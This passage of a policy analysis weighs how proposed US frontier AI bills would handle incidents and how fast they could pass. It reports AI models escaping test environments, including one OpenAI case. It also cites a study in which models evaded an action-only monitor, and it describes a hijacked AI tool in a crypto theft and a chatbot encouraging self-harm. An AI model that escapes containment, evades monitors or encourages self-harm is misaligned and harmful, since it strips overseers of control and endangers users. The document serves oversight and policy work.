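|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack aided by a foreign open model | Yes, in the July FRONTIER, Hawley-Blumenthal and Romney bills | Yes, but hard to enforce abroad | Almost none over downloaded copies | Romney bill |
| Theft of a US developer's weights | Yes, in the same three bills | Security standards (Romney); security plan (FRONTIER) | Report within 72 hours (FRONTIER); no power over the thief | Romney bill before the theft, FRONTIER after it |
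| Unreleased model escapes inside its developer | Yes, in FRONTIER, Hawley-Blumenthal and SAFE AI; doubtful in Romney and Lieu-Moran | Testing or risk summaries | Emergency order if the danger is great enough (FRONTIER, SAFE AI) | SAFE AI Act |
| Theft or failure through an AI user's badly secured tool | At most the company that supplies the model | None for the company using the tool | Perhaps an order to block accounts (Lieu-Moran) | Lieu-Moran bill, in part |
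| Military strike blamed on AI | The model perhaps, but not how the military uses it | None on choosing targets | None in practice | None |
| Harm to many individual users | The model, but mostly not this harm | None aimed at this harm | Lawsuits under the AI LEAD Act | AI LEAD Act |

### A foreign model that anyone can download

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a frontier model. A small group in Ohio downloads them, removes the safeguards and uses the model's advice to make a virus that kills 200 people.

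None of the three bills with a compute threshold is limited to American developers. The text of the July FRONTIER Act published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan applies to companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a Chinese company that offers downloads to Americans. The U.S. Senate text of the Romney bill covers a model, including a foreign one, once it is accessible to users in the United States, though that wording makes the bill harder to apply to unreleased American models.

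The Romney bill would have required the developer to test the model and notify the Commerce Department before release. Anyone who knowingly released a model that the department had prohibited could have faced up to 10 years in prison. But a company with no staff or assets in the United States could have ignored both the requirements and the penalty.

The Romney bill would also require American chip sellers and cloud companies to record each foreign customer's name, its owners and where it will use the product, and to report customers who could pose a national security risk. These duties don't depend on the foreign company's cooperation. Officials might have heard of the Chinese developer's model months earlier if the developer had rented American computers to train it, but they would have learned nothing from these reports if it had trained the model at home on Chinese chips.

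After the attack, the Commerce Secretary's first problem would be that FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk counts help with a weapon only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available". The developer could argue that the model's help is public because anyone can download it. A court would probably reject this, because the bill's exception for public information doesn't apply when the other source is also a foundation model. But the exception covers only "information", and a model that works out why an experiment failed provides more than information. Congress could settle this by specifying that help from an AI model never counts as publicly available.

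FRONTIER's exclusivity clause could prevent officials from keeping the Chinese model off American websites after the virus attack. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over technology from foreign adversaries to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. Officials might want to use the same powers against the model, but the clause would rule this out if they feared another mass-casualty attack, because "frontier developer" includes foreign companies. The Secretary would have to use an emergency order instead, which takes effect only when officials serve it on the developer in China. Limiting the clause to American developers would fix this.

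Even a valid order couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. Investigators might also struggle to prove that AI had helped, because the developer has no record of the prompts users enter into copies they run themselves.

### Stolen weights

In another case, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American model that is already on sale. The Romney bill has the strongest measures to prevent this. CISA, with help from the NSA, would develop or choose standards for protecting weights. Developers would have to follow them or pay up to $1 million a day, and the review office could check whether they complied. But the bill sets CISA no deadline for the standards and doesn't require companies to report a theft.

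FRONTIER would require a large developer to describe its security in its safety framework but would let it choose many of the measures itself. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even if the thief hadn't yet used them.

"Unauthorized access" to a model's weights is enough to trigger the reporting duty, so an engineer who opened the wrong folder could cause a federal report. But if a rival used thousands of fake accounts to collect the model's answers and trained its own model on them, the developer wouldn't have to report a theft of weights, because the rival would never have accessed them.

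An emergency order wouldn't bind the thief, who isn't acting together with the developer. But the Secretary could try to prevent a second theft by letting the company use the model only with better security. FRONTIER expressly allows orders that depend on "safeguards or security measures". However, the definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "storage" of a model, while the emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. If a company had retired a dangerous model but left its weights poorly protected, the model could be a catastrophic risk that the Secretary had no emergency power to address. Adding "storage" to section 8 would close this gap.

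### An escape before release

At least once, in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment. FRONTIER covers a similar escape fairly well, but how well depends on when the escape happens.

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and the model escapes a quarter of the way through, after 7.5 × 10^25. The company is probably already a frontier developer, because it has started training a frontier model. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more compute than the threshold, and this one hasn't reached it. The company could argue that it had nothing to report. Counting a run's planned compute, as well as the compute already used, would solve this.

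Once a model passes the threshold, the company has fewer good arguments. It might argue that a model still being tested doesn't meet the definition of a foundation model because it isn't "used in interstate or foreign commerce". A court would probably disagree, since other parts of the bill plainly cover internal use.

The company might also argue that "loss of control" means losing control of a released product. The government could respond that the drafters wrote "loss of control over a deployed model" in the section on state laws but left out "deployed" in the list of reportable incidents. Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate.

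The company would have to report even an escape that did no damage, but it could keep using the model unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

If managers want to hide an escape, their engineers may be the only other people who know about it. An engineer could report it through the channel open to the public, but the under secretary must review every incident report from a developer and only "may" review one from the public. An engineer's warning deserves the same attention as a company's report.

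The Senate text of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would involve the Energy Department earlier. The bill's testing program would develop containment protocols for dangerous systems, but only as recommendations.

The SAFE AI Act looks like the best fit for this incident, because government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, and the Commerce Secretary could halt it. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as requiring approval before release. If that is its main check, a model could escape before the company applied for approval.

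### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

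The frontier bills apply to companies that develop models. If an exchange like Binance builds a tool on another company's frontier model, neither FRONTIER nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires the exchange to secure the tool, limit what it can do or report that someone has taken it over.

Could the theft at least count as a catastrophe under FRONTIER, so that the model's developer had to report it? The loss is large enough. Cryptocurrency is intangible property, which the bill includes, and $6.3 billion is more than six times the threshold. The other conditions are harder to meet:

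- **Human oversight:** A theft by a model counts only if it happens "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The hackers may have overseen the hijacked tool closely, and the bill doesn't specify whose oversight matters.
- **Evading control:** A risk also counts if the model evades its user's control. The exchange lost control of its tool, but the developer could answer that the hackers took control and the model evaded nothing.
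- **Contribution:** The bill excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". If Segal is right that most of the attack needed no AI, the developer has a reasonable defense.

The Lieu-Moran bill may fit better, because one of its triggers is a system that does something its operator didn't intend and causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Moving customers' money to North Korea would seem to qualify. If the tool ran on a large developer's hosted model, Homeland Security could order that developer to block the account the tool used. That might prevent another theft, but it wouldn't recover the money. If the exchange ran the model on its own computers, Homeland Security would probably have no company to order, since the bill applies only to companies that offer the technology to others.

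If hackers took over an electricity company's AI tool and caused a blackout, 20 people might die and shops might lose $2 billion in sales. The deaths would fall short of FRONTIER's threshold, and the lost sales probably wouldn't count as "damage to, or loss of, property", although spoiled food would. The Lieu-Moran bill counts economic damage more generally.

Older proposals fit the blackout better. The Thune-Klobuchar bill would have required electricity companies to assess the risks of AI systems that help run the grid, but it died in January 2025. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have renewed a 2015 law that helps companies share information about cyber threats, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. DLA Piper notes that companies sharing such information would have had protection from lawsuits. Such sharing could help other exchanges spot the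 same attack. The July FRONTIER Act kept mainly the rules for frontier developers and left out the renewal.

### The Minab strike

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-based Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

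AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

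Even if investigators found that a model had chosen the school as a target, FRONTIER would probably not apply. Its list of catastrophic risks covers deadly conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, which Amodei's account would rule out. The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The laws of war require commanders to take feasible precautions but don't make every mistaken strike illegal, so lawyers could argue for years about whether this one was lawful.

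The exclusion doesn't mention foreign governments, so an ally that used the same American model for the same strike would get no exemption. The strike would still have to fall within the bill's list.

FRONTIER would also let a developer that supplies a model under national security confidentiality delay its usual public report and send it only to the under secretary. Commerce would then know something about the model's risks, but the bill would give it no say in how the military chooses targets.

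The Romney bill doesn't cover conventional weapons. The Lieu-Moran bill might apply if the system did something its operator didn't intend and killed at least 10 people. Homeland Security seems very unlikely to shut down a system the armed forces were using in a war.

Congress would do better to write a separate provision for the annual defense bill. It could require the military to check targets against current images and to record what the AI system recommended and what people then verified. A law on testing commercial models before release would require neither. Such records would also help settle the dispute over Minab.

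### Harm spread over many users

Suppose a popular chatbot encourages self-harm in thousands of conversations with teenagers, and 60 of the teenagers die over a year. The total is above FRONTIER's threshold of 50, but the deaths don't arise "from a single incident". Encouraging self-harm isn't on the bill's list of catastrophic risks either.

IAPP said it was no surprise that the June draft lacked provisions on children's safety, because the House Energy and Commerce Committee was already working on a separate package for that. FRONTIER would also let states keep their laws on minors, including rules on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls, so a parent in California might lose little if Congress passed it.

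The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could cover the chatbot because it defines loss of control very broadly. If the developer had told the chatbot never to encourage self-harm, a reply that did so would be behavior that "deviates from rules established by human designers". The Energy Department could collect data on how often this happened but couldn't order the company to change anything.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rules might not help either. They cover unintended actions against third parties, and the developer could argue that the teenagers, as users of its product, weren't third parties. The AI LEAD Act would be much more useful because it would let injured users sue no matter how many people were hurt at once.

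### Which incidents are likeliest?

The available figures measure the six incidents differently, so any ranking is rough. Harm to individual users is the easiest to find. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents of all kinds in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Its figures come from the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, so some of that rise may come from closer press coverage.

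OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed, but with that many people, even a small rate of bad answers could affect a lot of them.

Attacks through badly secured AI tools have also happened more than once. In August 2025, hackers stole access tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent, and used them to reach customer data at more than 700 organizations, by Google researchers' estimate. As in the Binance theft, the tool was useful to attackers because its owners had connected it to valuable systems.

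Escapes look increasingly likely. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed several cases in September 2026 alone. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, and recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. This shows models are getting better at escaping when told to, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would try without instructions.

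The evidence on whether AI helps people carry out biological attacks is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since treated its Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with some known chemical or biological weapons.

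In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the same danger. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% a year if AI matched a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. That would raise the five-year chance from about 1.5% to about 7%. Forecasts of such rare events are very uncertain, but a small chance of so many deaths is a good reason to prepare.

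A foreign open model would make the danger harder to control. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. If the same gap held in biology, Congress would have little time to act after a warning from an American laboratory before anyone could download a similarly capable model for free.

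The likelihood of a theft of model weights is harder to estimate, because the thief will hide it and the company may too. Military use will probably produce more disputed strikes, since armed forces now rely on AI for many decisions and often keep the details secret.

The frontier bills are therefore poorly suited to the most likely incidents. They do little about hijacked tools or harm to individual users. They are more useful for escapes, which are likely enough to justify a law on their own, and for rarer disasters in which many people could die.

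### Passing the bill at hand

After a shock, Congress may pass whichever bill is available, even if it deals with a different problem. The vote that Hawley and Blumenthal demanded on their year-old bill in September 2026, as Solender reported, could have had that result. They cited hacks by AI agents, but the bill gave the government no power to stop an agent already attacking someone.

Sponsors also write bills with the latest danger in mind. Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the June draft, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That is a sensible reason for a bill on frontier models. The draft would still let an exchange give a badly secured AI tool access to its customers' money, but after the Binance theft, concern about AI's cyber abilities could make such a bill look like the obvious answer.

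A bill that fits the incident poorly could do lasting damage if members of Congress then decided they had dealt with AI. Hashim raised this objection to Anthropic's draft bill, warning that it could end the opportunity to legislate and prevent stronger rules. Companies would also have an excuse to resist a second law until they had seen how the first one worked.

A badly matched law can still build an agency's capacity. In 1962, Congress was considering Sen. Estes Kefauver's bill on drug prices and competition when the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress dropped most of the pricing measures. The law's best-known new rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was safety.

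The law still turned out to be very useful, because its proof requirement shaped modern drug testing. The law also made companies wait for Food and Drug Administration approval before selling a new drug, a change that fitted the event better. Before 1962, they could sell one if the agency didn't object in time.

The comparison is less encouraging for a new AI office, because the Food and Drug Administration already had scientists and inspectors who could use the new powers, while the July FRONTIER Act provides no budget for such staff. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents as a warning. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

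A law that doesn't address the incident that prompted it is still worth passing if it funds staff and gives them useful work to do before the next one. Obernolte's CAISI bill would do some of this after almost any of the six incidents, provided Congress also supplied the money. FRONTIER's reporting duty would also be useful, because officials need to know about escapes and thefts of weights even after a different kind of incident.

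When Rep. Sara Jacobs's office released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, Don Beyer, one of the bill's sponsors, said Congress must act swiftly and also "get it right". After an event like the Binance theft, members could do both by adding a short section to whichever bill they passed. The section could require financial companies to limit what their AI tools can do without a person's approval, and let existing financial regulators enforce that requirement. Those regulators already have examiners and know the companies, so they wouldn't have to wait for a new AI office.

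## How fast each bill could be passed and take effect

Congress could pass a frontier AI bill in a day if nearly every member agreed, but the new law might still do very little for 18 months. How fast a bill passes depends mostly on who objects, while the delay after enactment depends on the deadlines in the text and how quickly an agency can meet them.

### Fast routes through each chamber

The Senate's quickest route is unanimous consent. A senator asks that a bill pass, and it passes in seconds, without a committee vote, unless any senator objects. Republicans blocked two AI safety bills this way in September.

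If someone objects, the majority leader needs 60 votes and some patience. Suppose the leader starts on Monday 1 March 2027:

1. The leader moves to take up the bill and files a petition to end debate on that motion. The Senate votes on the petition on Wednesday.
2. Opponents can use up to 30 more hours, which lasts until Thursday evening. The Senate then takes up the bill, and the leader files another petition to end debate on the bill itself.
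3. The Senate votes on that petition on Monday 8 March. After another 30 hours, it can pass the bill late on Tuesday.

One senator can therefore delay a bill by more than a week even if 60 senators support it. Disputes over amendments could add several days.

The House can move faster under "suspension of the rules," a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. The House passed the Take It Down Act this way in 2025. If a bill lacks two-thirds support, leaders can bring it up under a special rule, which takes a few days and needs only a simple majority.

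Leaders can use either House procedure to skip the committees, but a chair with a claim on the bill will usually want some changes first. The July FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. According to the U.S. Senate text, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to Senate Commerce, although the Energy Department would run its program. Members of the Senate Energy Committee could reasonably ask for a say, and under unanimous consent any one of them could stop the bill by objecting. After a disaster, settling such claims would probably take days, because few chairs would want to be the one delaying the response.

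### Attaching a bill to defense or spending legislation

Both must-pass routes have good precedents. Congress included the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, in the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2021. President Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. An AI measure in a defense bill therefore gets some protection from a veto, since members who care little about AI may still vote to save the defense bill.

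In December 2021, negotiators left a measure on reporting cyber incidents out of the defense bill. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Senate approved the measure by unanimous consent five days later. President Biden signed it into law as part of a spending bill on 15 March, less than three weeks after the invasion. The text was ready, the threat of Russian cyberattacks made it urgent, and the spending bill was about to pass anyway.

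The main obstacle on this route is that the negotiators need agreement from party leaders and from the committees that handle the added subject. A committee chair who opposes a measure can often keep it out. Supporters of overriding state AI laws met this obstacle in 2025, when they failed to get their measure into the defense bill.

The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 was well advanced by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. No frontier bill is publicly known to be part of either, and Hashim and colleagues' comparison of 4 December mentions no plan to attach any of the three newest proposals. The defense bill could still include a narrower AI safety provision, because such bills often run to well over 1,000 pages. The previous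 year's act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence. A provision like that can be useful, but it doesn't require developers to report an escape or give anyone the power to stop a model.

The spending bills were further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting markup on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. It would provide nearly $1.1 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted for CAISI is less than 0.01% of that. That money would normally come from the bill that funds the Commerce Department, but leaders often combine several spending bills into one package. Adding new regulatory powers would be harder because both chambers have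 rules against writing general laws into spending bills, though they can set those rules aside when enough members agree.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

| Route | Until 3 January | From 3 January |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | Any senator can object | Same rule, but sponsors must reintroduce the bill |
| House suspension | Johnson decides which bills come up | Jeffries is set to decide; a two-thirds vote will still need many Republicans |
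| Defense authorization | Open until Congress passes the final text | If the fiscal 2027 bill becomes law, probably closed until late 2027 |
| Spending bill | Open if leaders accept the addition | Open in early 2027 if Congress hasn't finished the fiscal 2027 bills |

The President could also kill a bill passed in the last days of a Congress by not signing it, because an unsigned bill dies if Congress adjourns for good before the President's ten days to act run out. This could happen to a bill that reached the White House after 22 December, and Congress couldn't override it.

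After an incident in December, adding an AI bill to the defense bill would probably give it the best chance of passing, if the defense bill's text were not yet final. In January, Congress would do better to pass a separate bill or use an unfinished spending package. Reintroducing the AI bill would take a day, but Congress would no longer have to finish before the session expired.

### A calendar of deadlines

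The table shows the latest dates the texts would allow if the President signed every bill on 1 February 2027, so an agency could act sooner.

| Date | Time after signing | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Immediately or almost immediately | Hawley-Blumenthal: duty to take part in testing. July FRONTIER: emergency orders. SAFE AI: halting orders |
| 2 May 2027 | 90 days | Hawley-Blumenthal: testing program |
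| 31 July 2027 | 180 days | Romney: new office. July FRONTIER: three sets of rules and a reporting channel |
| 27 January 2028 | 360 days | Hawley-Blumenthal: recommendation to Congress for permanent oversight |
| 1 February 2028 | One year | Romney: standards, model evaluation and regulations. July FRONTIER: large developers must have hired an auditor |
| 1 August 2028 | 18 months | SAFE AI: most other measures |

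The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the earliest duty. Its ban on deploying a model without taking part in the testing program would apply as soon as the bill is enacted, but the Energy Secretary would have 90 days to create the program. Read literally, the bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying a model before there is a program to join. A court would probably accept that a company willing to take part had complied. The sponsors could avoid this problem by starting the ban on the day the program opens.

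The Romney bill is slower. Commerce could take 180 days to set up the office, and the office would then have another 180 days to send Congress its organization chart. If both took the full time, the chart would arrive on 27 January 2028, five days before the evaluation, the standards and the regulations were due. If a developer submitted its results on 1 February and the office accepted them that day, the developer might not get an answer until 6 May 2028, 15 months after the President signed the bill. This assumes that the Senate had confirmed someone to run the office.

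The sponsors' summary of the July FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives no start date for the emergency orders. A federal law takes effect when the President signs it unless its text sets another date, so the Commerce Secretary, who already has a department and lawyers, could probably issue these orders on the first day. But the Secretary would get no warnings from IVOs at first, because IVOs couldn't get licenses until the under secretary had written the licensing rules.

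Rules finished on time may still take effect late, because federal law generally delays a major rule, such as one costing companies $100 million a year, for 60 days so that Congress can review it. If the government treated FRONTIER's licensing rules as major and published them on 31 July, they would take effect on 29 September. Agencies also miss deadlines, as CISA did even though the 2022 cyber reporting law gave it about three and a half years to finish its rules. Congress could save several months by letting the under secretary issue temporary rules immediately and take comments afterwards.

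The SAFE AI Act's early halting orders would be useful in an emergency, but Hashim and colleagues call the 18 months before most of its measures take effect "a very, very long wait". Some of that wait is defensible, since CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards. The incident reporting duty needs much less preparation and could start within a week, because companies can send reports to an email address.

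Hashim and colleagues give no start date for the MONITOR Act's approval requirement. If the requirement took effect on signature, no company could release an advanced model until the new regulator, which would begin with no staff, was ready to approve it. A one-year delay would give companies a reason to rush out as many models as possible before the deadline. Congress could let CAISI use its existing relationships with developers to give temporary approvals until the regulator is ready.

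### Does a waiting bill become the crisis law?

Many people in Washington assume that after a disaster Congress will pass whatever bill is already waiting. For a particular bill, that takes five things:

1. **Text:** The bill is complete enough to put to a vote.
2. **Sponsor:** Someone in Congress is pushing it.
3. **Fit:** It would give the government something useful to do about the incident.
4. **Floor time:** Leaders in both chambers let members vote on it.
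5. **Signature:** The President accepts it, or Congress overrides a veto.

All five were present in 2002. The Senate Banking Committee approved Sen. Paul Sarbanes's bill on company accounts and auditors on 18 June, as memories of Enron faded. A week later the telecom company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated its accounts by almost $4 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July. President George W. Bush signed the final version, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on 30 July, 35 days after WorldCom's admission.

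The argument is weaker than that example suggests, because people remember the bills that were already drafted before a crisis and then passed more than the ones that failed. After a gunman murdered 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, senators negotiated a bill to widen background checks on gun buyers. It had committed sponsors from both parties and a President eager to sign it, but it got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

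An existing bill isn't always necessary either. In September 2008, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to buy troubled assets from banks. The House rejected an expanded version nine days later. Congress then passed another version, and President Bush signed it on 3 October, 13 days after the proposal. When the President and the leaders of both parties badly want a law, their staff can write one quickly. An existing bill matters more when Congress wants to act but the President and party leaders have no plan of their own.

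A bill can have fairly good odds at each step and still have poor odds overall. If each of the five steps had an independent 70% chance of success, a bill would clear all five about 17% of the time (0.7^5). The steps aren't really independent, because a disaster serious enough to get a bill floor time would also make the president more likely to sign it. But it wouldn't return a retired sponsor to Congress or complete an unfinished draft.

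The table applies the five conditions to an incident in early 2027. The assessments of floor time and signature are the least reliable because they require judging how people would act under pressure.

| Bill | Text | Sponsor | Fit | Floor time | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill | Complete | Weak: Romney has retired | Weapons and cyber risks before release | Unlikely | Uncertain |
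| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Complete | Strong | Finds dangers but can't halt a model | Possible | Possible |
| July FRONTIER Act | Complete, with small errors | Divided: Trahan has a newer version | Good for escapes and imminent mass harm | Possible without the override of state law | Uncertain: it limits the President's powers |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Public | Strong | Can block dangerous models | Good in the House | Uncertain |
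| Lieu-Moran bill | Complete and short | Strong | Good for hosted models after an incident | Good | Possible |
| MONITOR Act | Complete | One sponsor | Best before a release | Possible in the Senate | Unlikely |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft, still open to change | Strong | Broadest | Possible after a markup | Unlikely |
| Senate draft | None public | Uncertain after the talks stalled | Could block unsafe releases | Depends on Cantwell | Possible |

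The Senate draft can't be enacted yet because it doesn't have text ready to pass. The SAFE AI Act has the same problem for now. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. If they spent as long revising it as Obernolte and Trahan spent on theirs, a bill would be ready around 20 January.

The July FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, but it is still weak on the sponsor condition because Obernolte will be in the minority in January and Trahan, who will be in the majority, now prefers her own revision. The two could still work together on the emergency orders, which are separate from their disagreement over state law.

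The President's signature is the hardest step to judge, because Trump has accepted some oversight but wants to control it. The Lieu-Moran bill would suit him fairly well, since it gives a new power to one of his Cabinet secretaries. The MONITOR Act could appeal to him if officials persuaded him that it only formalized existing reviews. But signing it would mean accepting a full licensing regime from Adam Schiff, one of his best-known opponents, who led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial.

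### Executive action, a new bill or a short law

The White House could act before Congress voted on anything. If a company agreed, a phone call might be enough to take a model offline. Executive deadlines can also be short. The SI Force gave developers only about four weeks to hire auditors.

The President would have more trouble with a company that refused to cooperate. Export controls have worked before, but they depend on a foreign connection. The main law on economic emergencies also requires a threat at least substantially from abroad, so it wouldn't clearly cover an American model that escaped from an American laboratory. The advocacy groups wrote in their September letter, published by ARI, that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

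Executive officials also can't easily force companies to disclose information. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring developers to tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Jay Clayton's SI Force could ask for that information now, but companies would find a legal duty much harder to ignore.

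A completely new bill could fit the incident better than any existing one, because its drafters would know whether the problem was a stolen model, a test environment or a careless user. But few congressional staff have written law on frontier models, and the July FRONTIER Act still contains drafting errors after seven weeks of public revision. A new bill would probably reuse old text. DLA Piper notes that the June draft took in several existing bills, including a 2026 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act.

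The most practical option is a short law that combines emergency powers with incident reporting. Congress could assemble most of it from existing text:

- **Emergency orders:** Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act, with court review of a provisional order after about 10 days and without the clause that makes it the only federal route.
- **Reporting:** FRONTIER's 72-hour duty, with reports going to CAISI from the day after enactment.
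- **Money:** $100 million for CAISI, with permission to hire experts at higher pay.
- **State law:** A sentence keeping all state AI laws in force.
- **End date:** Two years after enactment, so that Congress has to return to testing and standards.

Members of Congress have already shown interest in both main parts. A House bill introduced on 25 June would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their shutdown bill a month later, and Stanciuc reported in September that Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a Senate bill on the same subject.

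The groups that wrote to Senate leaders would object, with good reason, that a short law falls below their minimum. It could also close off stronger regulation, as Hashim feared Anthropic's draft would. An expiry date would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that Congress acts in time. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it. Companies might also prefer to let the AI law expire and return to voluntary arrangements.

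If Congress waited to pass a complete law, officials would have no clear power to stop the model in the meantime, even if agreeing on testing rules took only two extra months. Under most of these bills, the testing rules wouldn't start for at least another six months anyway. It makes sense to pass the emergency powers first, provided that supporters of stronger rules don't treat those powers as enough.

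### Ranking the bills

This ranking is for a serious incident in early 2027. It combines the chance that a bill passes within about two months with how soon the bill would give the government a useful power.

1. **Lieu-Moran bill:** It is short, has sponsors in both parties and gives its shutdown power to an existing department.
2. **July FRONTIER Act:** Its emergency orders could start at once, and it has the best reporting rules. Democrats would probably insist on removing its override of state law, which might cost it Republican votes.
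3. **Hawley-Blumenthal bill:** Two active senators are pushing it, and the program would start within 90 days. It couldn't halt a model.
4. **Revised FRONTIER Act:** It suits a Democratic Congress better than the July version but has no Republican sponsor.
5. **SAFE AI Act:** It has early halting orders and the strongest long-term rules. The text is unsettled, and its limits on capability growth would be hard to get past a Republican filibuster or the President.
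6. **MONITOR Act:** Approval before release is a large change for Congress to accept in two months from a bill with one sponsor.
7. **Romney bill:** Its lead sponsor has left, and its veto might not work for a year or more.

Obernolte's CAISI bill would probably pass faster than any of the seven ranked bills. It isn't ranked because it would give the government no power over a company after an incident.

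The Romney bill's place at the bottom of the list is fairly certain, since it does badly on both speed and support. The order of the top three is much less certain, and the type of incident could easily change it. The Lieu-Moran bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so an escape from a test environment would favor the July FRONTIER Act. If employees revealed that a company was hiding a dangerous model that hadn't yet hurt anyone, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might come first, because it is meant to make companies open their models to inspection.

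There is perhaps a one in three chance that any of the seven bills would pass within two months in roughly its present form, a guess based partly on how little Congress did in September. A short law made from pieces of several bills looks more likely. The Senate draft could also overtake all seven if Thune and Cantwell settled their differences and published a text before the incident.
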